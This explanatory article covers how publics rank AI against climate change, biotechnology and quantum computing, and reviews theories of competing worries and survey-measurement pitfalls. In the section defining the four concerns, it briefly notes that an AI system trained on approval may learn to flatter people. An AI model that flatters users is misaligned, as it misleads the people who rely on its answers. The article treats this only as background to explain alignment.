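# How Publics Rank AI Against Other Emerging Risks, and Whether Fears Compete for Attention

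## What it means for one fear to compete with another

People hear warnings about many dangers at once, including climate change, engineered viruses, artificial intelligence (AI) and computers that could break today's encryption. Psychologists, political scientists and communication researchers study how publics rank such dangers and whether alarm about one lowers concern about the rest. Displacement is a fall in worry, attention or priority for one issue caused by a rise in another. Two ideas dominate the field. The finite pool of worry is the hypothesis that people have limited emotional capacity for worry. The issue-attention cycle is Anthony Downs's account of how public interest in a problem rises and then fades.

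Two American polls from September 2026 seem to conflict. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. But in Gallup's long-running *Most Important Problem* series, about 1% of Americans named the advancement of computers or technology as the country's most important problem. Other problems may have crowded out AI, or the gap may exist only because the two questions measure different things.

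The same gap appears within a single poll of 3,008 registered US voters, reported in The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026). In the poll, 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, and 6% put AI among their two top issues. A quarter of all respondents thought extinction was likely but left AI out of their top two. Only about 2% did both, so most of those who ranked AI high had some reason other than extinction. The headline's "don't care" is an overstatement, because the poll shows only that these voters care more about two other issues.

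### Five responses to one hazard

Take an invented respondent, Ruth, a hospital clerk of 52, and one hazard, AI slipping out of human control.

Ruth's *judged likelihood or severity* is her estimate of how probable the harm is and how bad it would be. She puts the chance at one in five this century and expects a catastrophe if it happens. *Worry* is an emotion, and she feels little of it about AI; she loses sleep over her mother's health. *Attention* is the time and notice she gives the subject. She reads about AI most days because her hospital has just bought an AI system and her son sends her articles. *Salience* is how readily an issue comes to mind and how much it affects her political choices. When a pollster asks what will decide her vote, she talks about rents and doesn't think of AI. *Priority* is how high she ranks a problem when she must say which ones deserve action first. She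 puts AI third on a list of ten because she thinks the work has to start before the danger arrives.

This is all consistent, but a researcher would count Ruth as unconcerned if they had only her worry score and as absorbed if they had only her reading habits.

Real respondents also separate judgement from worry. *Worry and Risk Perception* (Sjöberg, 1998) found only a weak correlation between how risky people judged a hazard and how much they worried about it. *Political Orientation Moderates the Relationship Between Climate Change Beliefs and Worry* (Gregersen, Doran and colleagues, 2020) analysed interviews with 44,387 people in Israel and 22 European countries. It found a correlation of 0.29 between expecting bad effects from climate change and worrying about it, so either answer accounts for about 8% of the variation in the other (0.29 squared).

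*Determinants of priority for risk reduction* (2002), a study of what makes people want action against a risk, found evidence to the contrary. Worry largely explained who wanted action, and judgements of probability largely explained worry. The results may differ partly because of how the questions were worded. The 2002 study asked how probable the harm was for the respondent and for others, while the European survey asked how bad climate change would be for people across the world. Someone can expect climate change to be disastrous elsewhere without feeling much alarm themselves.

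Even specialists' top concerns are not always the risks they rate most severe. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 AI experts, overreliance on AI and unsafe use of it ranked 20th of 24 risks by severity but eighth when the experts picked the three areas that concerned them most. Part of the gap may reflect who answered, since experts rated severity only within their own fields but chose their top concerns from the full list.

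Salience is the most loosely defined of the five terms. In *A review of public issue salience*, Dennison (2019) judged political scientists' use of the concept "underspecified and, at times, contradictory". One difficulty is that people are poor at reporting which issues influence their judgments. In *Attention distribution as a measure of issue salience*, Jenke and Munger (2022) therefore used mouse-tracking to record which information participants looked at while judging three hypothetical candidates on a computer. What participants looked at matched their verdicts on the candidates better than did their own statements about which issues mattered.

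Any test of whether one fear displaces another has to distinguish between responses such as attention and worry, because one can fall while the other does not. *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) found that as worry about COVID-19 and attention to it rose, people paid less attention to climate change but did not worry about it less.

### Measures that force a trade-off and measures that allow one

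Newspaper front pages and television newscasts have limited room. In *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction*, Zhu (1992) put the usual *New York Times* front page at seven or eight stories and a network newscast at 12 to 15. If a story about AI gets one of those places, another story loses it, whatever the audience feels. News websites have far more room, but their readers have no more time. Zhu also reported that people who may name as many important issues as they like name four or five at most, on average.

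Rankings force competition in the same way. A respondent who ranks four concerns must assign the places 1, 2, 3 and 4, so moving AI up pushes something else down. The places always add up to 10, so the differences between respondents must cancel out across the four items. If all the items vary equally, the average correlation between any two of them must be −1/(*k* − 1), where *k* is the number of items. *Ranking vs. Rating* (Hino and Imai, 2008) gives this as about −0.33 for four items and −0.09 for twelve. People who ranked AI, climate change, biotechnology and quantum computing at random would therefore appear to trade each fear against the others.

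This arithmetic has misled researchers before. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart had Europeans rank twelve national goals, and concluded that people who want free speech and more say at work are at the opposite end of a scale from people who want order and a stable economy. After Japan's upper-house election of 2007, Hino and Imai asked one randomly chosen group to rank the goals and another to rate each goal separately. After they corrected for the biases of both formats, the two sets of goals correlated positively. They concluded that the ranking task and Inglehart's statistical method had together produced the apparent opposition.

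The most-important-problem question, the open-ended item behind the 1% figure, is close to a ranking. Gallup accepts more than one answer, but the answers for September 2026 add up to only 133%, or about one and a third per person. In *On the Salience of Political Issues*, Wlezien (2003) describes a person's most important problem as the issue with the highest product of two quantities, how much the person cares about the issue and how far things are from what that person wants. Suppose a voter scores AI 6 for importance and 5 for how bad things are, which makes 30, and scores rents 5 and 8, which makes 40. The voter names rents. If rents then ease and the 8 becomes a 4, their product drops to 20 and the voter names AI, without having changed any opinion about AI.

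Wlezien found this pattern in American data. Between 1973 and 2000, an indicator of the state of the economy and one of Americans' dislike of Russia together accounted for about 68% of the yearly variation in mentions of problems that were neither economic nor foreign. That estimate is imprecise because it rests on only 28 yearly figures. Technology is one of those other problems, so mentions of it can rise or fall for reasons unrelated to technology. Rewording the question helps little, since Jennings and Wlezien found that British answers about the "most important issue" were strikingly similar to answers about the "most important problem".

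A worry scale lets respondents tick "very worried" for every hazard on the list, or for none, so it takes evidence to establish whether worry about AI lowers worry about climate change. Alarm about one threat could instead spread to others, which is called affect generalisation. Scales are biased towards this second result because some people tick the same box for every item, which creates positive correlations between unrelated worries. Hino and Imai cite a 1980 American survey in which about a tenth of respondents gave all thirteen items an identical score. Following the same people over time removes much of the distortion, because someone who habitually ticks high boxes will do so both before and after a new threat appears.

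Naming a hazard also affects how many people say they worry about it. In *Do closed survey questions over-estimate public perceptions of food risks?*, Gaskell, Hohl and Gerber (2016) compared two questions from a survey of 26,961 people across the European Union. When interviewers asked an open question about problems and risks with food, 8% of respondents mentioned gene technologies. When interviewers listed specific risks and asked about each, 82% said they worried about gene technologies. Gaskell and colleagues suspect that direct questions inflate worry, partly because people form an opinion on the spot. Open questions, however, understate worry. Nobody raised animal welfare unprompted, yet 63% said they worried about it when asked, so failing to mention a risk is weak evidence that someone is unconcerned about it.

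The Quinnipiac University Poll question named both AI and human survival, whereas Gallup's named no hazard. That difference and the near-ranking format could explain most of the gap between 73% and 1%, even if no fear displaced another.

Even survey questions that contain the word "priority" may let people endorse everything. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a 2023 poll in which 70% of US voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war. Respondents could agree without giving pandemics a lower priority. In *A framework for classifying climate change questions used in public opinion surveys*, Kenny, Geese and colleagues (2024) sorted the questions in more than 315 surveys. They caution that calling an issue the most important can be "costless" and need not show that a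 person would put it first when it conflicts with other goals.

### The four concerns

AI refers to computer systems that do work that used to require human thought. Fears about it range from lost jobs and criminal misuse to loss of control, in which systems act against people's wishes and people cannot stop or correct them. AI alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, even when the systems are more capable than people. The problem arises because developers train modern systems on examples and feedback rather than writing their aims line by line, so a system can learn whatever scored well in training instead of what the developers intended. For example, a system that earns high scores for answers people like may learn to flatter them. Such mistakes become harder to catch once people can no longer judge the system's work.

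Climate change is the long-term warming of the planet, mainly from burning fossil fuels. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *The hidden consensus on climate change* (2026) observes that people judge it partly by the weather and other risks they have lived through. Biotechnology alters living things or their genes for human use, and worries about it range from genetically modified food to engineered pathogens. Quantum computing uses the physics of very small particles to do certain calculations far faster than ordinary computers, and the main fear is that it will break the encryption that protects bank accounts and private messages.

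### Several publics

National percentages average over people who fear different things. Concerns also differ between countries. In a 2025 survey of 107 countries, people in the United States and only eight others most often named politics as their country's biggest problem, according to Axios' *The economy is the world's most important problem, but not America's* (2026).

In the United States, worry about technology differs by party. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* reports that 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned that a technology would end the human race. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found a gap twice as wide on jobs, with 50% of employed Democrats and 32% of employed Republicans worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI. Politics also affects how strongly belief is linked to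 worry. In Gregersen and colleagues' European climate data, people who expected climate change to have bad effects were more worried, but the difference was smaller on the right than on the left.

*Who prioritises what?* (Off and Trastulli, 2025) found that older generations in six Western European countries gave most issues higher priority than younger ones did, apart from a few that voters associate with the left. The surveys it used asked about the priority of each issue separately, because a "most important" question cannot show how people regard the issues they leave out. An older public may thus look more concerned about nearly everything. One comparison suggests this pattern may extend to AI. About 40% of Harvard undergraduates surveyed in 2024 agreed with the statement on extinction risk that 70% of US voters had accepted the year before, though Harvard students differ from the average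 voter in much besides age.

These divisions complicate any test for displacement, because national figures can show a trade-off that no individual has made. Suppose more Republicans who never named AI start to mention immigration, while some Democrats who did name AI lose interest after a month with little AI news. Immigration rises in the national totals and AI falls, but nobody has exchanged one fear for the other. National figures can also hide real displacement. AI could displace climate change among the young while a heatwave raises climate concern among the old, so that the national figure for climate stays the same. To tell such cases apart, researchers need to interview the same people repeatedly or run experiments that give a warning to only some participants.

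## Theories of limited worry and limited attention

Researchers who think dangers compete disagree about which resource is limited. Some psychologists think it is people's capacity to worry, while sociologists, communication researchers and political scientists mostly point to news space, legislators' time and audiences' patience. If the capacity to worry is limited, alarm about AI should make people less concerned about climate change, whereas if only news space is limited, climate stories may disappear while readers stay as concerned as before.

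### The finite pool of worry

The hypothesis grew out of research on how people prefer to time emotional events. In 1991 the psychologists Patricia Linville and Gregory Fischer found that people generally preferred to have two emotionally powerful events, such as two losses, some time apart rather than close together. They explained this with a "renewable resources" model, in which people have a limited emotional capacity for absorbing events and the capacity recovers with time.

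The Association for Psychological Science credits the pair with the term "finite pool of worry", but their finding does not show that one worry displaces another, and may even suggest the opposite. If a second loss displaced the distress from the first, two losses on one day would hurt less than two losses a month apart, and people should prefer to have both on the same day.

Hansen, Marx and Weber (2004), in *The Role of Climate Perceptions, Expectations, and Forecasts in Farmer Decision Making*, looked for displacement among farmers in the Argentine Pampas. In September 2002, nine months after Argentina defaulted on its debt, 14 farmers planned a season's crops for two imaginary plots and rated from 0 to 10 how much they worried about politics, the climate, the price of inputs such as fertiliser, and crop prices at harvest. They then received a forecast of a very dry spring, planned the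 season again and gave new ratings.

After the forecast, average worry about the climate rose from 7.5 to 8.4, and worry about politics fell from 8.6 to 8.1, although the political situation in the exercise had not changed. The other two ratings fit the hypothesis less well, because worry about input prices rose from 4.7 to 6.5 and worry about crop prices from 8.1 to 8.3. The sum of the four averages rose from 28.9 to 31.3, whereas a strictly fixed pool of worry would have kept it the same.

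The fall in political worry was also statistically weak (significant only at the 10% level), and the study had no comparison group that planned twice without seeing a forecast. Hansen and colleagues noted that farmers who worried more about politics tended to worry less about the climate, with correlations of −0.50 before the forecast and −0.47 after it. With only 14 people, the 95% confidence interval around −0.50 runs from about −0.81 to +0.04.

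*Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk* (Weber, 2006) discusses the same farmers as part of a wider argument. Weber holds that people react to danger through two mental systems, a fast one based on association and feeling and a slow one based on analysis. When the two disagree, people usually follow feeling, which is also the main thing that moves them to protect themselves. Climate change aroused little feeling because few people had suffered harm that they connected with it. Weber warns that making the danger more vivid to address this could lower concern about other risks, and advises scientists and policymakers to consider which "portfolio of risks" they want to keep in the public's awareness.

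Weber supports the warning with the farm exercise and by observing, without figures, that fear of terrorism after September 2001 seemed to reduce Americans' concern about the environment and civil liberties. This account of the farm exercise omits the rise in worry about input prices, as does the one in *What Shapes Perceptions of Climate Change?* (Weber, 2010). The 2010 paper adds that attention is also scarce and links a fall in American concern about climate change to the 2008 recession. Sisco and colleagues, including Weber, wrote in 2023 that there was no conclusive evidence for the finite pool of worry. They also distinguished it from the finite pool of attention, the related hypothesis that attention is limited and shifts from one threat to another.

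The worry hypothesis combines several claims, and evidence could refute any of them:

1. Total worry has a ceiling. Researchers would refute this if they kept adding threats and found that people's total worry kept rising with no sign of levelling off. In practice nobody measures all of a person's worries, so a defender can always suppose that some unrecorded worry, about money or a sick parent, fell to make room.
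2. Different threats draw on the same capacity. If alarm about AI lowered worry about climate change but never worry about money, however strong the alarm, people would seem to have several pools.
3. The pool is nearly full. Someone with capacity to spare can take on a new worry at no cost to the old ones, so displacement should be greatest among people who already worry a lot. If the least worried people show just as much, a shortage of capacity is not the reason.
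4. The new worry causes the old one to fall. Evidence against this would be an equal fall in a comparison group that received no warning, since people may simply give lower ratings the second time they answer.
5. The exchange happens within one person. Researchers who follow the same people over time would refute this if those whose worry about AI rose most were no more likely than others to worry less about climate change.

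If Linville and Fischer were right that emotional capacity recovers, displaced worry should return after a while, even if the newer threat remains. Weber's two papers keep the idea that this capacity is limited but do not develop the idea that it recovers.

### Single-action bias

In 1997 Weber coined the term single-action bias for the tendency to take one protective step against a danger and then stop. The proposed explanation is that worry prompts people to act, but any protective action, even one that does little good, reduces the worry and with it the motive to do more. Weber cites radiologists who stop searching an X-ray after finding one abnormality and so miss others. Similarly, farmers who were concerned about global warming in the early 1990s changed how they farmed, changed how they priced their crops or lobbied the government, but hardly ever did more than one of these.

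Stopping after one precaution can also be sensible, because the first reduces the danger and a second may then add too little safety to be worthwhile. To establish a bias, a researcher has to show that the second precaution was still worth taking.

The Argentine evidence is mixed. In the planning exercise, farmers who expected to give more attention to one kind of decision did not expect to give less to the others. Hansen and colleagues suggest this is because the farmers made the hypothetical plan all at once, so the first action had no chance to relieve their worry. In the farmers' real practices, those who could store grain were less likely to irrigate (a correlation of −0.52) or to have bought crop insurance (−0.47). But only 8% of the farmers irrigated, or about two people. The first correlation would be −0.52 if 17 of 23 farmers had grain stores and both irrigators were among the other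 six.

Single-action bias could also mislead researchers testing the finite pool of worry. Someone who installs solar panels may worry less about climate change afterwards, and a researcher who measures only worry could wrongly conclude that a newer threat had displaced that concern.

### Downs's issue-attention cycle

In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the American economist Anthony Downs argued that public interest in a problem tends to fade on its own. He thought Americans' perception of most domestic crises follows a regular cycle more than it follows real conditions.

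The cycle has five stages. In the pre-problem stage, the problem exists and is often at its worst, but only some experts and interest groups are alarmed. In the second stage, alarmed discovery, the public becomes aware of the problem, often after dramatic events such as the urban riots of 1965 to 1967, and is euphorically confident that society can solve it quickly. In the third stage, people gradually realise how much they would have to give up to solve the problem, partly because many of them benefit from the arrangements that cause it. Cars, for example, create smog and congestion but also let millions of people travel freely. In the fourth stage, interest declines because people become discouraged, bored or so uncomfortable that they avoid the subject. The problem then enters the post-problem stage, which Downs called a "twilight realm of lesser attention", where interest occasionally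 revives. It still gets more attention on average than it did before its discovery.

Competition is a secondary cause of fading interest in Downs's theory. By the fourth stage, a newer issue has usually begun to draw people away with its novelty, but the theory implies that discouragement and boredom could reduce interest even without a rival issue.

Downs expected only some problems to go through the cycle, generally those with three features to some degree. First, most people suffer from the problem much less than a minority does, usually under 15% of the population in Downs's examples. Second, the arrangements that cause the suffering significantly benefit a majority or a powerful minority. Third, the problem lacks exciting qualities or has lost them, as happened when television stopped showing riots every night. Each feature that one of the four concerns has is a reason to expect public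 attention to it to fade.

| Concern | Do most people escape direct harm? | Do its causes benefit a majority or a powerful minority? | Does it lack excitement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Yes so far, though many workers fear for their jobs | Yes: users, employers and developers | No: new systems and incidents keep supplying news |
| Climate change | Partly: extreme weather harms growing numbers | Yes: people who use or sell fossil fuels | Partly: storms are dramatic, slow warming is not |
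| Biotechnology | Yes | Yes: patients, farmers and companies | Mostly, outside food scares and outbreaks |
| Quantum computing | Yes: no known machine has broken the encryption people rely on | Unclear: most benefits are still to come | Yes: broken encryption gives cameras little to film |

Even a food scare can fail to become a big story. StarLink, a genetically modified maize not approved for human consumption, got into American food. In late December 2000, news reports revealed that the US Environmental Protection Agency had known of the contamination as early as 1997. According to Nisbet (2006), major news organisations still did not treat the affair as a front-page political scandal.

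Downs's features separate the four concerns poorly. One feature, that the problem spares most people, fits nearly every danger that has yet to do its worst. Whether it fits also depends on whether one counts harm already done or harm expected, because an AI catastrophe that killed everyone would not spare most people. The concerns must then be separated mostly by how exciting they are, and observers can easily fall into circular reasoning by judging a problem's excitement from the attention it gets.

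Public attention to the environment, Downs's own example, followed his cycle, but support for action did not. Resources for the Future's *Environment an enduring concern* reviewed about ten years of polls and found that "pollution/ecology" had largely disappeared from Americans' answers to an open question about the country's biggest problems, while support for environmental protection had lasted. Downs had expected this issue to last longer than most, as the conservative blog Power Line recalls, but his theory is hard to refute because it doesn't state how long a cycle should take.

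Critics have also objected that Downs ignored how attention to one issue can raise or suppress attention to a related one. Others point out that activity inside government can outlast public interest. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) found that organisational activity peaks during or just after the peak in public concern.

### Public arenas

Rogers, Dearing and Chang (1991), in *AIDS in the 1980s*, contrast accounts in which an issue passes through stages towards resolution or demise with a "public arenas" view, in which many problems compete for limited space. The sociologists Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk proposed that view in *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems* (1988). An arena is any place where people discuss and define public problems, such as a newspaper, a court, a legislature or a charitable foundation. Hilgartner and Bosk argue that each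 arena has a "carrying capacity", the number of problems it can handle at a time.

A problem can grow quickly because attention in one arena draws attention in others. A lawsuit over an AI system might lead to a newspaper story, the story to a legislative hearing, and the hearing to more stories. Limited space, competition from other problems and the need for sustained drama then constrain that growth. People who promote a problem respond by redefining it to keep attention on the subject. For example, when "AI will take your job" loses its effect, campaigners may turn to "AI will harm your children".

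Geels and Penna (2015) summarise Hilgartner and Bosk's hierarchy of problems competing for public attention. A handful reach "celebrity status", a larger group gets some attention through the efforts of activists and professionals, and most remain at the margins. Global warming rose in this hierarchy during the heat and drought of 1988. Before then, scientists' warnings alone had attracted little public notice.

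Hilgartner and Bosk also thought that sympathy has limits. As Zhu reports, they distinguished between concern about problems that affect a person directly and "surplus compassion", the concern left over for everything else. This resembles the finite pool of worry, except that personal problems come first. On this view, an illness in the family would reduce concern about a distant danger such as runaway AI, but not the reverse.

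Hilgartner and Bosk argue that a problem can hold public attention for as long as its promoters find new ways to dramatize it and no stronger competing problem emerges. Unlike Downs, they do not assume that the public tires of a problem after learning how much people would have to give up to solve it.

### Zero-sum agenda-setting

Agenda-setting is the influence of news coverage on which issues the public considers important. The classic studies ranked several issues by coverage and by public concern, then compared the two rankings. They assumed that issues compete with one another but did not test this. Later researchers often followed a single issue over time and ignored the others. In a preliminary test, Zhu found that the single-issue method overstated the effect of coverage by 30% to 78%.

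Zhu's alternative treats an issue's public as a balance between people won and people lost:

Δ*P* = *b* × Σ(*M* × *Qᵢ*) − *c* × Σ(*Nᵢ* × *P*)

Suppose the issue is AI. *P* is the percentage of the public that names AI as the most important problem, Δ*P* is the change in that percentage over a week, and *M* is the number of news stories about AI. For each rival issue *i*, *Qᵢ* is the percentage that names it and *Nᵢ* is the number of stories about it. Σ means the sum over all rivals, and all the figures on the right come from the week before. The constants *b* and *c* measure how strongly coverage moves people. The *b* term represents recruitment, in which news about AI draws people away from other issues, and the *c* term represents defection, in which news about other issues draws people away from AI.

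In a simple example, rents are the only rival issue and both constants are 0.01. If 10% of people name AI and 30% name rents, and 5 stories about AI and 10 about rents appear that week, AI gains 0.01 × 5 × 30 = 1.5 percentage points and loses 0.01 × 10 × 10 = 1. AI gains half a point overall with half the coverage of rents, because three times as many people can switch to it as can switch away. If coverage continues at that rate, AI levels off at 13.3%, which is a third of the 40% who name either issue and matches its share of the stories.

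Zhu tested the equation on the US budget deficit, the Persian Gulf conflict and the recession, using 16 polls and 48 weeks of news from June 1990 to April 1991. The deficit and the war drew public concern away from each other with similar strength (coefficients of about 0.53 and 0.47). News coverage drew concern to the deficit mainly around the government shutdown of October 1990, and to the war after Iraq invaded Kuwait and then again during the military build-up.

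News about the war or the deficit, however, increased concern about the recession, which Zhu attributes to reporters' speculation about damage to the economy. Recession news seemed to draw people away from the other two issues, but neither effect was statistically significant. Zhu still counts both effects among the four of six relationships that fit the zero-sum rule, so only the two between the war and the deficit clearly support it.

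Zhu also had only 16 polls and filled the gaps between them with straight lines. Many of the 48 weekly figures are therefore not separate observations, and the estimates look more precise than they are. The polls asked people to name the most important problem, so those who stopped naming an issue may still have cared about it. Zhu accepts that zero-sum competition has exceptions and cites a study in which coverage of AIDS, cancer and sexually transmitted diseases was either independent or mutually reinforcing. Stories about AI-designed viruses might likewise draw attention to both AI and biotechnology.

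### Long stability and sudden bursts

The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones focused more on governments than on audiences. In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), they argued that policy on most issues barely changes for long periods and then shifts abruptly. They called this pattern punctuated equilibrium, after a theory in evolutionary biology. A legislature can openly debate only a few issues at once, so it leaves the rest to specialised committees, agencies and interest groups, which work in parallel. Policy stays stable while these specialists share a favourable view of their subject. When an issue reaches the open agenda, outsiders get involved, describe it differently and may overturn the arrangement.

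American nuclear power was one of their main cases. In the 1950s a small group of officials, legislators and companies ran the programme and presented it as progress. Critics later presented it as dangerous and took their objections to the courts, state regulators and other congressional committees, where the original group had less control. By the end of the 1970s utilities had stopped ordering new reactors.

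Baumgartner and Jones attribute the jumps to limited attention, since officials receive far more information than they can act on. Officials may ignore warnings for years and then overreact when they can no longer overlook the problem. A budget that grows by 2% in each of 19 years and by 60% in the twentieth grows by about 5% a year on average, though its growth isn't close to 5% in any single year. In American government budgets, Baumgartner and Jones found more very small and very large changes, and fewer moderate ones, than a bell curve would produce.

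Baumgartner and Jones accepted that the waves of public enthusiasm Downs described do occur, but stressed that these waves can leave lasting institutions behind. An agency could therefore continue working on AI safety after voters had turned to other issues. An industry could also keep favourable rules for years because nobody outside a small group was paying attention.

### A worked example

Suppose a newspaper has 100 units of space for public problems and gives 50 to the economy, 30 to climate change and 20 to AI. Then an epidemic takes up 40 units. If the editors cut the other subjects in proportion, the economy gets 30 units, climate change 18 and AI 12. Coverage of AI has fallen by 40%, although nothing about AI has changed.

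Now suppose a group of readers rate their worries from 0 to 10. Before the outbreak, their average ratings are 7 for the economy, 5 for climate change, 4 for AI and 1 for an epidemic, a total of 17. Afterwards, worry about an epidemic rises to 8. Worry about AI rises to 5 because readers have begun to fear that someone could use AI to design the next virus. The other two ratings stay the same, so the total is now 25. If worry were a fixed pool of 17 points, only 9 would have been left for the other three risks, but readers gave them 17. Total worry grew even though news space was limited, so a researcher who looked only at the newspaper might wrongly conclude that the epidemic had made people less afraid of AI.

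A topic's share can also fall while its coverage grows. If the newspaper had doubled its space to 200 units, given 40% of it to the epidemic and split the rest in the same proportions as before, AI would have received 24 units, four more than at the start. Its share would still have fallen from 20% to 12%.

### What each theory predicts

The theories differ most clearly in what should happen when a new crisis arrives and when none does.

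| Theory | If a rival crisis arrives | If no rival arrives | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite pool of worry | Worry about older threats falls, most of all among people who already worry a lot | Worry stays much the same | The same people come to worry more about several threats, and no other worry falls |
| Finite pool of attention | People give older threats less time and notice, but may worry as much as before | Attention stays much the same | People follow the new threat closely and the old ones as closely as before |
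| Issue-attention cycle | Interest in the older issue fades faster | Interest fades anyway as people learn what a solution would cost | An issue with all three of Downs's features holds intense interest for many years |
| Public arenas | The least dramatic problems lose their places | A problem keeps its place while its promoters supply new drama | A stale problem keeps its place against fresh and dramatic rivals |
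| Zero-sum agenda-setting | More people name the new issue and fewer name the old ones | Each issue's share of concern follows its share of coverage | Coverage of one issue regularly raises concern about others |
| Punctuated equilibrium | Leaders drop the older issue while specialists carry on with it | Policy barely moves, then jumps | Policy follows problems in small, steady steps |

Affect generalisation, the spread of alarm from one threat to others, has the opposite effect to the one predicted by the finite pool of worry. If it is the stronger force, a warning about AI should raise worry about climate change too. A study that finds no change in climate worry is harder to interpret, because displacement and generalisation might both have occurred and cancelled out. Comparing people who were already very worried with people who could still worry more would help, since the finite pool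 theory predicts displacement only in the first group.

Most of these theories allow for a rise and fall in news coverage, so that pattern is weaker evidence for any one of them than its timing. Interest that drops within days of a rival crisis suggests competition, especially if it returns when the crisis ends. A slow decline through a quiet period fits Downs's theory better, provided that people have learned more in the meantime about the money and sacrifice a solution would require. If they have not, and the subject has run out of new events, the public-arenas account fits better.

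## Rating studies: why some hazards are feared more than others

The theories of limited worry and attention deal with what happens to old fears when a new one arrives, but they do not explain why people fear some hazards more than others. Psychologists have studied that question since the 1970s using the psychometric paradigm, in which people rate many hazards on many scales and researchers look for the few underlying qualities that account for most of the differences in their ratings.

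### The method

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *How safe is safe enough?*, asked Oregon members of the League of Women Voters (a civic organisation) and their husbands about 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles and food colouring to handguns and nuclear power. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study in 2013 with 75 Americans recruited online, keeping the hazards and instructions almost unchanged.

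Some participants judged each hazard's risk of death, and others judged its benefit to society. They gave the lowest item on their list a 10 and scored the rest against it, so a hazard that seemed twice as risky got a 20. Everyone then said whether each hazard was too risky, acceptable or safer than it needed to be, and by what factor its risk would have to change. Finally, everyone rated all 30 hazards from 1 to 7 on nine scales:

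- whether people take on the risk voluntarily
- whether death comes at once or after a delay
- how well the people exposed know the risk
- how well science knows it
- whether skill or care can prevent harm
- whether the risk is new or old
- whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers
- whether people can think about it calmly or dread it at gut level
- how likely a mishap is to be fatal

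Factor analysis reduces these nine scales to two, in four steps:

1. Researchers average each hazard's ratings over all participants. This gives a table with 30 rows, one per hazard, and nine columns, one per scale. In 2013 nuclear power averaged 5.28 for dread, and bicycles 1.61.
2. They correlate the columns. In 2013, hazards that exposed people understood poorly also tended to be newer (a correlation of 0.86), and hazards that people dreaded tended to be more deadly (0.75). The nine scales therefore hold much less than nine separate pieces of information.
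3. They calculate the weighted combination of scales, called a factor, that captures as much of the variation in the table as possible. They then calculate another factor, uncorrelated with the one they have, that captures as much as possible of what is left.
4. They name each factor after the scales most closely tied to it, and plot every hazard on a map with the two factors as its axes.

A scale's loading on a factor is its correlation with that factor, and the square of the loading is the share of the scale's variation that the factor accounts for. In 2013 the dread scale had loadings of −0.20 and 0.90 on the two factors, so they accounted for 4% and 81% of its variation. Across all nine scales, the shares averaged 47% and 37%, so two numbers per hazard kept 84% of the variation in the original nine.

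One factor is unfamiliarity, which psychologists usually call "unknown risk". It is high for hazards that are new and poorly understood and have delayed effects. The other is "dread risk", which is high for hazards that people feel are uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal and involuntary.

The calculation gives each scale's weight on a factor, but researchers choose the factor's name, and the name does not always fit well. Fischhoff and colleagues called their factors "technological risk" and "severity". In their data, the dread scale had a slightly higher weight on the factor now called unfamiliarity (0.67) than on the one now called dread (0.60). Lack of control was also grouped with unfamiliarity in 1978, but mainly with dread in 2013.

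### Where hazards fall on the map

In 1978 nuclear power scored far from the other hazards on both factors. In 2013 it still had the most extreme average of all 30 for dread, deadliness, involuntariness and lack of control, but it had fallen to tenth on unfamiliarity. Participants rated its risk at 64, behind only handguns at 77 and ahead of motor vehicles at 50, although cars kill far more people.

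*Perception of risk* (Slovic, 1987) mapped a longer list of hazards. It placed DNA technology, the genetic engineering of the day, near the top for unfamiliarity but only a little above average for dread.

People ranked the 30 hazards by risk in much the same order in 2013 as in 1978 (a correlation of 0.83), even though both groups were small and unrepresentative.

It is less clear that unfamiliarity frightens people. In 1978, a hazard's newness had almost no correlation with its perceived risk (0.05). In 2013, among hazards that people dreaded equally, the less familiar ones seemed less risky. But when Fox-Glassman and Weber used all nine scales as separate predictors, newer hazards seemed riskier. These estimates are fragile because they rest on only 30 hazards and nine heavily overlapping scales. *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication*, a critique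 of this research, concludes that novelty has little effect on perceived risk. On this evidence, quantum computing's unfamiliarity is unlikely to alarm people unless they also come to see the technology as catastrophic or out of control.

### What Americans want their government to prevent

A person can judge a hazard very risky without wanting the government to spend money on it, so Friedman's *Priorities for Preventive Action* measured priorities separately from beliefs about danger. In June and July 2017, the survey company Qualtrics surveyed 3,000 American adults about 100 risks to life. These included all 69 risks that had killed at least 1,000 Americans in 2015, along with threats such as war, climate change, asteroid collisions and AI.

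Respondents saw two randomly chosen risks at a time and said which exceeded the other on some quality. They made 15 such choices about one quality, then 15 about another, until they had made 60. A random draw decided which of nine qualities each person judged:

- *Priority*: which risk the federal government should spend more money in total to reduce. A variant asked how it should spend an extra $1 billion.
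- *Harm* and *mortality*: which risk harmed more Americans last year, and which killed more.
- *Fairness*: which risk is more unfair to the people it harms.
- *Responsibility*: which risk the federal government has more responsibility to reduce.
- *Disaster potential*, *long-term growth* and *worry*: which risk could do more harm in a disastrous year, which is more likely to get worse, and which worries the respondent more.

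A risk's score on a quality is the share of its comparisons it won, so the average score is always 0.5. Each score is based on about 400 comparisons.

Respondents had a fair idea of what kills Americans. They got 72% of the mortality comparisons right, and their mortality scores correlated at 0.82 with actual deaths (on a logarithmic scale). Their ratings of harm correlated closely with their ratings of mortality (0.94). But harm alone accounted for only about a third of the variation in priority, compared with 83% for harm, fairness and responsibility together.

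Unfairness was the best predictor of priority. When Friedman took account of six qualities and the type of risk, a risk judged more unfair in ten more of every hundred comparisons was judged a higher priority in about four more. The same increase for government responsibility was associated with between three and four more, and for harm with only about one more, which was not statistically significant. Respondents ranked terrorism, for example, 51st for deaths but second for both unfairness and government responsibility, and gave it the third-highest priority, after cancer and heart disease.

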